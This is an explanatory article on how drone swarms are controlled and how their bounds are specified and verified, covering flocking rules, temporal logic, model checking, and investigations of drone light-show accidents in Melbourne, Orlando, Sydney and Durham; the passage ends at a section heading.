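# Specifying and Verifying Bounded Behaviour in Drone Swarms

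## How drone swarms are controlled, and what it means to bound them

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that act together. Swarms already form pictures in the night sky, and engineers are developing others for surveillance, search and rescue, and war. Most of the aircraft are small quadcopters, each with its own flight computer, satellite positioning and radio. Because software runs on all of them at once, the group's movement depends as much on how the aircraft interact as on any single program.

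Anyone flying a drone swarm near people or buildings has to set bounds on it. A bound is a limit that the swarm must not cross, such as the edge of an airspace, a minimum distance between aircraft, a time limit, a limit on the number of drones, or a list of permitted actions. Engineers write the bounds into a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. Verification means showing that a model or program meets the specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the model fit the real task and the real aircraft. Without proper validation, a swarm that passes verification can still crash.

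Researchers disagree about which groups count as swarms. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, consider three candidates: the 75,000 rubber ducks of an annual river race in Chicago, a drone light show, and a murmuration of starlings. Most people reject the ducks and accept the starlings, but they disagree about the light show. Engineers tend to call it a swarm because the drones coordinate successfully, while biologists and psychologists look at the process that produced the picture and say it isn't one. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, reserve the term for decentralised groups, which would also rule out the light show. For someone setting bounds, the label matters less than what determines where each drone goes next.

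### Three control designs

A central script controls the drones in a light show. Before take-off, software on the ground computes each drone's path from launch to landing and checks that no two paths come too close. Each drone then follows its own path using the clock and its satellite position. This design scales very well. DroneXL (2026) reported a record of 22,580 drones flown from a single computer in Hefei, China, on 3 February 2026. Without the single-computer condition, the record is 33,615 drones, flown over Dujiangyan in Sichuan on 20 May 2026, according to Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously*. The design also helps with safety, because an engineer can inspect everything the group is meant to do before take-off. However, a drone following a plain script does not react to its neighbours, so a gust or a bad position fix can take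 it out of bounds even when every planned path was sound. This problem comes up again in the discussion of light-show accidents.

In central planning with onboard control, a ground computer collects the drones' positions during the flight, plans their movements and transmits the plans. Each drone's own controller then works out the motor speeds. The survey *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives Crazyswarm, which flew 49 miniature quadcopters in dense formation, as the standard example. This method is precise, but it depends on radio traffic, and the delay grows in proportion to the number of drones. *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (2025) reports that with hundreds or thousands of aircraft, collecting the data and sending the commands both become severely slow. Scripted shows avoid this problem because almost everything is decided before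 take-off and the drones need little communication in the air, which is partly why a group of twenty thousand is feasible.

With local rules there is no leader. Each drone runs a program, its local rule, on what it senses or receives by radio. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) breaks the program into a loop of four steps:

1. Read the sensors to find one's own position and velocity.
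2. Exchange these with other drones.
3. Compute the differences, such as distance and relative speed.
4. Derive one's own flight command from the differences and the goals.

The survey *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) calls such control "distributed" when the drones share information extensively and "decentralised" when each relies on its own sensors, while other writers use the two words interchangeably. Either way, the swarm can carry on after losing its ground station or several members. But the group has no pre-written path that someone could inspect before take-off.

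Real systems mix these designs, and a script can set a destination for drones that otherwise follow local rules.

### Three rules that make a flock

The best-known local rules come from computer animation. Craig Reynolds wanted to show birds in flight without drawing a path for each one. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave every simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, which most people now call separation, alignment and cohesion:

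- Separation: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
- Alignment: match their speed and heading.
- Cohesion: stay close to them.

Each rule yields a request for acceleration. Write pᵢ and vᵢ for the position and velocity of boid i. In a common modern form, the alignment request is the average velocity of its neighbours minus vᵢ, and the cohesion request is their average position minus pᵢ. Separation adds up a push away from each neighbour, stronger the closer the neighbour is. The simplest way to combine the requests is a weighted sum,

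aᵢ = w₁ · separation + w₂ · alignment + w₃ · cohesion,

where the weights w set how much each rule counts.

Boids released near one another soon head the same way at about the same speed, and small flocks merge into larger ones. When a flock with an added rule for steering round obstacles meets a column, it can split and pass on both sides. No rule specifies a common direction, a merger or a split. The flock can split because cohesion ties each boid only to its close neighbours, so half the flock can turn away without pulling the other half along. In an earlier version, Reynolds drew every boid towards the centre of the entire flock, which made a scattered flock converge on that point all at once.

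The weighted sum also had a safety flaw. Suppose a boid is flying at a wall, and one request is to turn left while another is to turn right. The two nearly cancel, and the boid flies straight on. Or suppose it is flying above a grid of streets between skyscrapers, where north and east are both good directions but their average leads into a building. Reynolds instead gave each boid a fixed amount of acceleration, which is allocated to the most urgent request first. He had found that the simple average worked "pretty well" under typical conditions, so a few ordinary trial runs could easily have missed the flaw. Drone designers must also balance competing goals, and *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* treats tuning the weights as a key part of a swarm's control program.

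### What "emergent" implies

The splitting of a flock is emergent behaviour, meaning that it arises from interaction between individuals and is not written into any individual's program. Such behaviour can be hard to foresee even when no chance enters the flock's motion. Reynolds's boids often surprised him, yet his model was "completely deterministic and repeatable" apart from its randomised starting conditions, and he could reproduce those by restarting the random-number generator.

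Vega and Nowzari distinguish three grades of emergence. In nominal emergence, the link between the parts and the whole is plain, as in a clock. In weak emergence, the whole clearly comes from the parts, but how it does so is obscure, as in a murmuration. Strong emergence would be a whole that nobody could reduce to its parts, and their example is consciousness. Only the nominal and weak grades are needed to describe drone swarms. They also argue that the classification depends on the observer, since behaviour that astonishes a spectator may be obvious to someone who knows the program.

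An engineer can rule out collisions without forecasting where each drone will be in ten minutes. It is enough to show that no possible run contains a collision, which can be much easier than prediction. The view, held by some writers, that the only way to learn what an emergent system will do is to run it is therefore too pessimistic for bounds. Forecasts are also far better over short periods than long ones. In an introduction to Reynolds's model, Stanford (2008) describes a flock's motion as orderly over small periods but difficult or even impossible to predict in the long term. Checks in flight therefore look only a few seconds ahead.

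Emergent group behaviour can still be defined precisely. Vega and Nowzari define the pattern of six robots circling a common centre by two measurements. The average speed must be above zero, and the "circliness" must be exactly zero. Circliness is the difference between the largest and smallest distances of any robot from the centre, divided by the smallest. A specification for real aircraft would allow a tolerance. Together, the two conditions form a collective property, a statement about the whole group that anyone can evaluate from recorded positions, whatever program produced them.

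### Safety, liveness and the language of time

A bound can apply to one drone, a pair or the whole group. The requirements in a specification can be safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, or liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

| Level | Safety | Liveness |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | It never leaves its geofence, a programmed boundary whose crossing triggers a set response | It eventually lands |
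| A pair | The two never come within 2 metres of each other | After losing radio contact they eventually regain it |
| Whole group | The radio network never breaks into two parts | Every part of the search area eventually gets a visit |

"No two drones collide" is a pair bound applied to every pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n drones, or 28 for eight drones and 499,500 for a thousand. A bound on the network cannot be judged from any single pair, because two drones may be far out of range of each other and still belong to one network through a chain of others.

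A swarm that never takes off satisfies every safety property in the table, which is one reason to specify liveness properties as well. A finite recording can show that a safety property was violated, for example by capturing the moment two drones come too close. It cannot refute a liveness property such as "a stray drone eventually rejoins the group", because the drone might have rejoined after the recording ended. Engineers therefore often add a deadline. "Rejoins within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because a recording can show that 60 seconds passed without the drone rejoining.

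To state such requirements exactly, engineers use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always" has the symbol □ (or G, for "globally") and "eventually" has ◇ (or F, for "finally"). If d is the distance between two drones, then

□ (d ≥ 2 m)

means that at every moment of the flight they are at least two metres apart, and ◇ landed means that at some moment the drone is down. Operators combine. The formula □ (lost → ◇ rejoined) requires that whenever a drone gets lost, it later rejoins. The order of the operators matters: □◇ connected requires that the group, however often it breaks up, always connects again, whereas ◇□ connected requires that from some moment on it never breaks up at all.

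Temporal logic is the most common notation in the field. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed 181 papers on robots of all kinds and found that 90 stated their properties in temporal logic and another 21 used a probabilistic version. *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026) uses temporal logic to specify a surveillance mission in which teams of drones with limited energy rotate in a fixed cycle while coverage stays at a prescribed level.

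### Why test flights are not enough

If one drone can be in any of k states, then n drones have kⁿ joint states. On a flat grid of 10 by 10 cells, if we record only which cell each drone occupies, k is 100 and three drones have a million joint states. Ten drones have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, and a computer that examined a billion of these every second would need about 3,200 years to examine them all. Also recording which of four directions each drone faces would multiply the ten-drone total by about a million.

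Some of this growth is avoidable. If the ten drones are identical and it doesn't matter which one is where, the number of arrangements drops from 10²⁰ to about 4 × 10¹³, and the same computer would finish in twelve hours. Testing those arrangements in real flights, at one a minute, would take about 80 million years. The grid is also a crude model of a drone, whose position and velocity take six numbers to describe. If each number can take just ten values, eight drones have 10⁴⁸ joint states.

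Testing therefore samples a tiny part of what a swarm can do. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on robot swarms and multi-robot systems and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% flew more than three drones.

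Engineers have four main ways of checking a swarm:

- Model checking is an automatic search through every possible run of a finite model for one that violates a property.
- Proof derives the property from the rules by logical steps, sometimes for any number of drones.
- Simulation runs the swarm in software many times, and a search can steer the runs towards conditions likely to make it fail.
- Checks in flight test the bound on board, from the drones' actual positions, and step in before the swarm crosses it.

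Model checking dominates the research. Azaiez and colleagues count 130 papers that use it, compared with 24 that use checks while the system runs and 18 that use machine-supported proof. The arithmetic above still applies to model checking. Luckcuck and colleagues also point out that a property that holds for a swarm of n robots may not hold for n + 1 or n − 1.

### Where intention and behaviour part

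A swarm can still do something nobody wanted even after engineers have verified that its drones always stay at least two metres apart. The fault can lie in three places.

The specification may omit a necessary requirement. If the engineers forget to include a geofence, a swarm can drift over a motorway and still meet its specification, as long as the drones keep their required distances. Writing the specification more carefully helps, but Luckcuck and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to list every unsafe situation in advance.

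The model may omit wind, lost messages, position errors or partial hardware failures. Luckcuck and colleagues report Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini's finding that a partly failed robot harmed a swarm more than a completely failed one. A robot whose wheels had stopped but which otherwise worked held the others in place. A model in which robots either function or disappear would miss this. Indoor experiments can hide similar gaps because, as Phillips and colleagues point out, precise motion-capture cameras and local WiFi remove the positioning and radio problems of outdoor flight. Crude models can still be useful. In another study that Luckcuck and colleagues cite, a simple simulation reproduced 32 of 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field tests, though reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one.

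Finally, the implementation may differ from the model. Programmers usually write swarm software by hand from the specification, so a proof about the model may not hold for the code. Timing can differ in subtle ways. Moving a program to another platform can change when the robots act relative to one another, which can change what the group does. *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (2025) addresses this by designing the robots' interactions in a formal notation for communicating processes. After corrections to the design, the collective behaviour stayed stable across large variations in timing.

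A gap in the model is not always easy to separate from a gap in the implementation. A late radio message, for example, reveals an error in the model if the model assumed instant delivery, but an error in the program if the model allowed a delay of a tenth of a second and the program keeps using messages older than that. Onboard monitors can catch both kinds of error by comparing the aircraft's behaviour with the model during flight. They cannot catch an omission in the specification, because they check only the bounds that someone wrote down.

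## Three drone shows that went out of bounds

Between 2023 and 2026, light shows in Melbourne, Orlando and Sydney each ended with dozens or hundreds of drones in the water or on the ground, and government investigators opened inquiries into all three. A central script controlled each fleet, so the accidents are evidence about geofences, failsafes and the checks people make before take-off, not about local rules. A swarm that ran on local rules would need these safeguards too.

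The evidence from Melbourne is by far the most complete. The Orlando evidence consists of a preliminary report and press coverage of the investigators' later conclusions. The cause of the Sydney incident is still unsettled.

### Docklands, Melbourne, July 2023

On the evening of 14 July 2023, the Australian Traffic Network launched 500 drones from a wharf at Docklands. They were to fly a ten-minute show over Victoria Harbour to accompany a sporting event at the nearby stadium. 427 of them ended up in the harbour, and divers found only 236 of those. Nobody was hurt.

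The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had unusually good evidence because the pilot's laptop had recorded its screen and nearby voices. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) combines that recording with footage from harbour cameras and logs from the drones that did not ditch.

Each drone was a quadcopter 36 centimetres across and weighed 725 grams. At their closest, neighbouring drones were about 1.5 metres apart. They had no sensors for avoiding one another, so they depended on accurate positions. Uncorrected satellite positions can be several metres out, so a receiver on the ground supplied corrections that cut the error to centimetres. Eight minutes before launch, the corrections were working and all 500 drones had an accurate fix.

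The show had at least five bounds.

| Bound | Value | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 8 m/s, the manufacturer's limit | The pilot's judgement |
| Separation | About 1.5 m | The script, as long as every drone kept to it |
| Height | 120 m | The pilot, when positioning the show |
| Geofence | A polygon 8–15 m outside the show area | Each drone's own software |
| Exclusion zone for the public | 70 m at full height | Ground crew and patrol boats |

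Only the geofence triggered an automatic response. A drone that crossed the geofence would try to fly back, and its motors would stop if it stayed outside.

The wind limit mattered most because other bounds depended on it. A drone that cannot hold its position cannot keep its distance from others or turn back at a fence. The operator had also assumed wind within the limit when it set the width of the exclusion zone, which it based on how far a drone could travel at top speed with an 8 m/s tailwind. The ATSB calculated that a 16 m/s tailwind would have required a zone of more than 100 metres.

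The pilot had also relaxed two of the bounds before take-off. A public jetty left room for an exclusion zone of only 47 to 54 metres, and the pilot raised the top of the show to 126 metres to clear the mast of a moored boat. The ATSB concluded that these breaches did not contribute to the accident, though they increased the danger to bystanders.

#### What the crew knew about the wind

The crew measured the wind with a handheld meter on the wharf. In the 40 minutes before launch, the steady readings ran from 5.5 to 7 m/s. The pilot also mentioned several gusts of 29 km/h (about 8.1 m/s), almost exactly the limit. The last reading, 7 m/s, came 13 minutes before launch.

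Wind usually strengthens with height, and the pilot pointed out that nobody had measured it where the drones would fly. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, replied that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock. Both expected the wind to drop. The official forecast for Essendon Airport, 11 kilometres away, gave 9 m/s with gusts of 14 m/s and no easing until 10 p.m.

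The pilot could have tested the wind by sending up one drone first. The operator's wind plan had included that option for about five weeks, but nobody had added it to the checklists pilots used, and the pilot didn't know about it. The checklist in force called for a wind reading every five minutes "if the pilot has capacity". The pilot had very little, because moving the show clear of the mast took up 18 of the last 30 minutes, mostly on the phone to a colleague who knew how to do it. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes, so the show couldn't launch late. When the copilot read out the last item on the checklist, the pilot's confidence, the pilot answered "terrified", and they launched about a minute later.

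#### From the first errors to the lost links

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch |
| 18:30:36 | The pilot sees drones circling when they should be hovering |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot counts more than 50 position errors |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones may fall on them |
| 18:31:11 | The drones set off for the show area, as scripted |
| 18:31:33 | Drones at the top fall into those below |
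| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the swarm to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every connected drone, and the first autopilot failure appears |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to stop the motors of a drone that is flying away |
| 18:32:30–18:32:50 | The laptop loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The mass loss of contact came less than two minutes after the copilot counted 50 errors. For the first half-minute, the drones were still stacked in ten layers above their launch grid, which was probably the best time to stop. They left anyway because the script ran on time alone. There was no rule such as "do not leave the launch area while more than ten drones are out of position", although the laptop already had the data to check it. Such a rule would have been a collective property in the sense of the previous section. The operator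 has since added several points in the launch sequence at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

The software did have a rule for single drones, which reported an error when a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its target. It classed the error as information, and the pilot was to step in only if the gap kept growing. This is reasonable when one drone wobbles, but at Docklands up to 397 drones had this error at once, and the screen still showed hundreds of separate minor problems. The threshold was also loose for the spacing, since two drones 1.5 metres apart can meet after each drifts 0.75 metres towards the other, without triggering an error.

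At least in the camera footage, the gaps between the drones closed because drones lost height. A perfectly even wind would have pushed the whole formation sideways without closing the gaps. The displayed wind speed rose from 8.3 to 18.5 m/s in 40 seconds as the drones moved out over the harbour. Wind force grows roughly with the square of speed, so an 18.5 m/s wind pushes more than five times as hard as an 8 m/s wind. The drones leaned into the wind, some by as much as 53 degrees, with their motors at full power. At that angle, only about 60% of a drone's thrust holds it up (the cosine of 53° is 0.6). Many drones therefore could not physically carry out the pilot's order to hold position, and they sank.

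#### A reading that nobody was watching

Throughout all this, the wind speed was displayed in the top right corner of the laptop's screen. The software estimated it from the drones' tilt, motor speed and drift. A new version of the software had added this function about three months earlier, but the pilots had received no formal training on that version, and neither the pilot nor the copilot knew the function was there. When the wind passed the limit, only the number changed, with no sound or warning message.

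The pilot told investigators that seeing the figure would probably have led to ending the show. There was time to end it, since the reading reached the limit about ten seconds after the launch command and the drones did not leave the launch area for about another 45 seconds. However, the ATSB did not list the missing alert as a cause, because investigators could not establish that an alert would have made the crew aware of both the readout and the breach. That seems a little generous to the software, given that the same program could show a message box the pilot had to acknowledge when a command failed to reach a drone. The ATSB still recommended that the manufacturer, Damoda, add a wind alert, and reported in its news release *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) that Damoda was considering one.

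At least 11 drones crossed the geofence. The fence response depended on drones being able to fly back inside the boundary, but many could not in wind at twice the limit. The investigators could not tell whether any drone also left the exclusion zone, which was the outermost bound. The lack of injuries is reassuring but does not show that none did.

### Orlando, December 2024

The second accident happened on 21 December 2024, when Sky Elements flew a holiday show of 500 drones at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Weather played no part, as the sky was clear and the wind was about 3 m/s. The drones, each weighing about a kilogram, rose in uneven layers. As they lit up and moved to form their first picture, some collided and fell. Video shows one of them flying fast towards the audience. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35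 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first reported, in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, that the crew had never sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths and that the centre of the show was out of line with the launch site. The board's conclusions followed in September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the drones' actual position. The centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths.

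The 5-metre shift of the whole show probably made drones collide with each other because the software has to match each drone on the ground with a starting point in the script. If the script's grid lies 5 metres from the real one, a drone can be given the path meant for another, and paths that were separate in the plan can then cross on the way up. The unsent file may have been part of the same problem, because corrected paths are no use if the file stays on a laptop. WDBO's account emphasises the misplaced centre.

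Separately, someone had entered the heading wrongly, which rotated the show by about 7 degrees and brought it about 18 metres closer to the spectators. A 7-degree rotation moves a point by about 12% of its distance from the pivot, so an 18-metre shift corresponds to a point about 150 metres away. An error of that size is easy to miss on a laptop map.

The geofence should have limited the damage, but the rotation had also brought it closer to the audience, so a drone could follow the wrong path exactly without crossing the fence. The fence's buffer was also too large, which let drones stray further towards the crowd before the fence reacted. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. If both errors shifted the fence directly towards the audience, it was as much as 22 metres closer than it should have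 been, mostly because of the heading.

This was mainly a failure of validation, as defined in the previous section. The planned paths may have been safe relative to one another, but nobody had confirmed that the plan matched the site. Sky Elements had no formal procedure for a second person to check the centre, the heading, the fence or the state of the drones, so the bound that protected the audience depended on one pilot typing several numbers correctly.

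Shortly before the show, the pilot was also dealing with about five drones that would not accept their launch data. The crew restarted the entire fleet, which fixed all but two, and they took those two out of the show. WDBO also reports that when the crew adjusted the show's centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. This did no harm if the other two were the ones left on the ground, but if they flew, they used a different centre from the rest of the fleet. Since then, Sky Elements has allowed more time for setting up, expanded its pilot training and required the chief pilot or a second-in-command to verify each show before launch.

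#### Letting the show go on

After the collisions, the pilot chose not to stop the show. Pausing it and recovering the drones in mid-air would have taken several steps and sent them along other paths, and the pilot judged it safer for the audience to let them finish. All but about 48 drones completed the show and landed normally. Of the others, the operator recovered 42, police picked up one, and five probably sank in the lake.

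Carrying on may well have been right, though it sounds reckless. Once the drones had got through the tangle at take-off, the script was the only set of paths that anyone had checked for collisions. But the crew had just learned that something in the set-up was wrong without knowing what, and the fleet flew about 18 metres closer to the crowd than planned for the rest of the performance. The good outcome doesn't prove that carrying on was the right decision, since a pause might have ended well too. The main problem was that the pilot had no prepared way of stopping that was clearly safer than carrying on.

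### Sydney, May 2026

The most recent and least clear case occurred on 25 May 2026, when a show above Darling Harbour went wrong during the Vivid Sydney festival. Skymagic made and operated the drones, which took off from Cockle Bay. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) reports a fleet of about a thousand drones. The ATSB lists 89 as lost in collisions with the water and the ground, with no injuries.

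Skymagic has blamed radio interference. It has also said that no drone left the safety boundary, but some witnesses dispute this. The ATSB opened an investigation (AO-2026-080) and expected to finish it in the last quarter of 2026. No final report appears to have come out by early December.

The ATSB has filed the accident under "datalink", among other headings, but this does not confirm the interference account, because a lost link can be a symptom of an accident as well as its cause. The ATSB also filed Docklands under "datalink", and the mass loss of contact there came after the wind had overwhelmed the drones.

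"Radio interference" could also mean several things. If Skymagic's fleet worked like the one at Docklands, losing the link to the ground computer would stop the pilot from giving orders, but each drone could still follow its script. Losing the positioning corrections would be worse, because errors would grow from centimetres to metres, which is more than the distance between neighbouring drones. Interference with the satellite signals themselves could leave a drone with no usable position. In each case, the failed assumption would be that a radio channel stays clear throughout the show, but the remedy would differ.

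The two sides may mean different lines by "the boundary". A drone can cross the geofence and still come down inside the exclusion zone, and somebody on the quay can't see either line. Drones hitting the ground is little evidence by itself that they crossed one, since they could have fallen at the launch site. Position logs would normally show whether they did, but if interference corrupted the drones' positions, the logs are least reliable for the drones in dispute.

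The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated a 540-drone show held in Durham on 29 March 2025, which used the same drone model as the Orlando show. One drone began to climb because its estimates of position and altitude were wrong, possibly after a worn motor had set it vibrating. It reached 196 metres, outside its geofence, and its motors cut out as designed. It landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the 60-metre buffer that the operator had kept clear around the show. A drone's geofence relies on the drone's own estimate of its position, which may be wrong. Video from the shore could therefore matter as much as telemetry in the Sydney case, and the ATSB planned to review both.

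Durham also shows that a geofence limits where a drone flies under power but not where it lands. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at 120 metres takes about five seconds to fall. If it is crossing the fence at 15 m/s when this happens, it would land about 75 metres outside, so a show needs a wide exclusion zone beyond the fence.

### When the same cause reaches every drone

The fault at Durham was confined to one drone. At Docklands, though, the wind acted on all 500 drones, and in Orlando a few wrong numbers went out to nearly the whole fleet. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause makes many units fail, and it makes ordinary reliability figures misleading. Suppose each drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a show. If the failures are independent, a fleet of 500 loses one drone every two shows on average, and the chance of losing ten or more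 in one show is about one in six billion. If a common cause can bring down ten or more drones at once, the chance of losing that many is about the chance that the cause occurs.

Experience with independent faults can therefore be falsely reassuring. The Docklands pilot had flown about 30 shows and had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, but that night about ten appeared within half a minute. The operator's risk assessment listed drones falling into the water as a hazard, but its precautions were against losing a few drones. Most concerned batteries and aircraft inspection, and divers were on hand to retrieve any drones that fell in.

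Failsafes often have the same limitation. They suit one faulty drone among healthy ones, and the results can be quite different when hundreds of drones use them together.

Landing in place is a sensible response for a single drone with a failing autopilot, provided nothing is underneath, because it needs no route and very little navigation. In a light show, there is usually another drone underneath, because a picture that faces an audience stands upright, with drones hanging above one another. If every drone descends at the same moment and speed, the gaps between them last until the lowest ones touch down, and then the others land on top of them. If each drone reacts only to its own errors, some descend through neighbours that are still holding position, and none of them can detect the others.

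Over a harbour, landing in place also means landing in water, and the Docklands drones did not float. The operator had accepted this. Waterways were the preferred sites in its manual because they keep the public away, and the crew's last resort for a drone with a failed autopilot was to put it in the water. Ditching one drone is a cheap way to protect people, but protecting them by ditching hundreds means losing most of the fleet.

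It isn't clear how many of the 427 drones went down this way. The ATSB's summary attributes most of the descents to failsafe modes. However, the last status the laptop received from most of the drones showed that they were still trying to hold position, and the manufacturer concluded that they sank because their motors could not provide enough lift. Some may have switched to landing after they lost contact, since their regulator required a failsafe for a lost link, but this can't be confirmed because the logs went into the harbour. Lack of lift looks like the better explanation for most of the losses, which would mean that the hold order and the wind were the main problem and the landing failsafe played a smaller part.

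Returning to the launch site poses little danger to one drone in open air, but hundreds returning together from different parts of a picture, without sensors, are likely to cross paths. The ATSB reports that a return command to the whole swarm would probably have caused multiple collisions, yet the operator's general emergency procedure allowed for such a command. A mass return could also start without a command, because a drone heads back automatically when it crosses the geofence or runs low on battery. A strong wind could trigger this by pushing a formation through its fence, or by forcing hundreds of drones with similar batteries to drain them at full power.

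Holding position is the natural first command when something looks wrong, because it keeps the drones apart for as long as they can hold it. It fails when wind is the common cause of the drones' problems. Stopping the motors works in any weather, but the drone then falls and may hit whatever is below it.

A better monitor, such as a trusted program that can override the rest of the software, could have stopped the Docklands drones from leaving the wharf. It would have done little in Orlando if it had taken the show's centre and heading from the same laptop. To catch a common cause of failure, a check needs its own source of information, such as a second person with a map or a single drone sent up to test the wind.

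Stopping a show safely also takes planning, because any failsafe that takes hundreds of drones off their scripted paths puts them on routes that nobody has checked. Designers could compute a way to land from each stage of the show and check it along with the script. A pilot who sees 50 errors in the first half-minute could then land the whole fleet on routes that had already been checked.

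## Model checking a swarm that is meant to stay together

In *ANTS (Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm)*, Curtis, Mica and colleagues (2000) proposed exploring the asteroid belt with a swarm of 1,000 spacecraft of about a kilogram each. A transport ship would release them, and NASA expected to lose 60 to 70%. Most would be workers carrying one instrument each, while rulers would choose which asteroids to study and messengers would relay data. A radio exchange with Earth could take more than 40 minutes, so the swarm would have to make its own decisions. There would be no full set of planned paths to inspect before launch, as there is for a drone light show.

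Testing could not give enough assurance for such a mission, because some errors appear only when messages arrive in a particular order, and one error can be fatal. A missing line of code may have destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander. In *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration*, Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues therefore looked for a mathematical language in which to specify ANTS and predict its emergent behaviour. They wrote part of the specification of a ruler in each of four languages.

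| Language | What it handles well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Sequential Processes | Messages between craft, and errors in their timing | A way to analyse emergent behaviour |
| WSCCS, a relative of the above | The probability and priority of each action | A lasting memory for goals that change |
| X-Machines | Goals and knowledge that change during the mission | Predictions about several craft together |
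| Unity Logic | Proofs about the states a craft can be in | An account of why a craft chooses an action |

They concluded that no single language was sufficient and proposed blending them, mainly X-Machines with WSCCS. Even a blend would have left gaps, because none of the four could express how a spacecraft decides that it has met its goals or sets new ones. Their closest result to a prediction was that a ruler spends a third of its time on each of communicating, reasoning and processing data. That result follows from the frequencies they had assigned to each action, and it doesn't help an engineer determine whether 1,000 craft will stay together.

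ANTS remained a concept, and NASA's *ANTS* website is now an archive. According to NASA's *What is Starling*, the swarm the agency flies today consists of four small satellites in low Earth orbit.

### Staying together by counting neighbours

Winfield, Sa and colleagues, in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, chose a much simpler swarm and a single existing language, temporal logic. Their robots run the alpha algorithm, which Nembrini (2005), in *Minimalist Coherent Swarming of Wireless Networked Autonomous Mobile Robots*, developed for small wheeled robots with short-range radios. Each robot decides locally. It doesn't know where it is or where the others are, only how many it can hear. Apart from avoiding collisions, it follows three rules:

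1. Go straight ahead, checking by radio at regular intervals how many neighbours are in range.
2. If the number falls below a threshold, α, turn 180 degrees and go back.
3. When the number recovers, turn in a random direction and go straight ahead again. Without this turn, the swarm would collapse in on itself.

Two robots that follow these rules behave as if an elastic band joined them. They drift apart, lose contact, turn back, meet and set off again. This works only if both robots turn back. Nembrini and Winfield warn in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots* that if only one reacts, the result can be an "endless pursuit", because identical robots move at the same speed.

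In a larger group, a robot that turned back at every lost contact would pull the swarm into a clump. The threshold therefore lets it ignore some losses, but it may ignore one that disconnects the swarm. The algorithm proved unreliable when Nembrini and Winfield simulated it, with the swarm staying connected in 85% of runs with 20 robots and 66% of runs with 60.

### A finite model of an endless journey

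To cover every possible run, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied model checking. Their requirement was that every robot is connected infinitely often. For each robot i, they wrote

□◇ conᵢ,

where conᵢ means that robot i has at least α neighbours in range. A robot may lose contact any number of times, but it must always regain it eventually. They set α to 1, so one neighbour was enough.

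A model checker can refute this liveness property if the model has a finite number of states, although no recording can. If a run returns to an earlier state, the robots can repeat the steps in between for ever. A loop in which some robot never has a neighbour is therefore a complete counterexample.

Dixon and colleagues make the model finite by putting the robots on a small square grid, with at most one robot in each cell. A robot faces north, south, east or west and moves one cell at a time. It can receive signals from any robot in the eight cells around it. The edges wrap round, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom and can travel north for ever. Each robot is in "forward" mode during normal travel and "coherence" mode when it is trying to get back to the others.

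On a 5 by 5 grid, a robot has 25 possible positions, four headings and two modes, which makes 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states, three have 8 million, and four would have 1.6 billion.

Because the grid wraps around, a robot that has lost contact with the group can appear to regain it. On a 4 by 4 grid, for example, a robot three rows ahead is also one row behind. Dixon and colleagues therefore used no grid smaller than 5 by 5. They also proved that any failure that doesn't depend on the wrap-around also occurs on every larger grid, at least when the robots move in step.

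Finally, the researchers had to decide when each robot moves. They tried four models of timing and checked two robots on grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, and three robots on 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 grids. The verdicts were the same for every grid size.

| Timing model | Order of movement | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| In step | All move at the same moment | True | False |
| Strict turns | One at a time, always in the same order | False | False |
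| Non-strict turns | One at a time, each once per round, in any order | False | False |
| Fair asynchrony | One at a time in any order, as long as every robot keeps getting turns | False | False |

"True" means the requirement holds in every run from every permitted starting position. "False" means at least one run violates it, and that run may be rare. The three "false" rows for robots that move one at a time are not independent results. Non-strict turns allow every run that strict turns allow, and fair asynchrony allows all of these runs too, so a failure under strict turns implies a failure under the other two.

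### How the third robot gets lost

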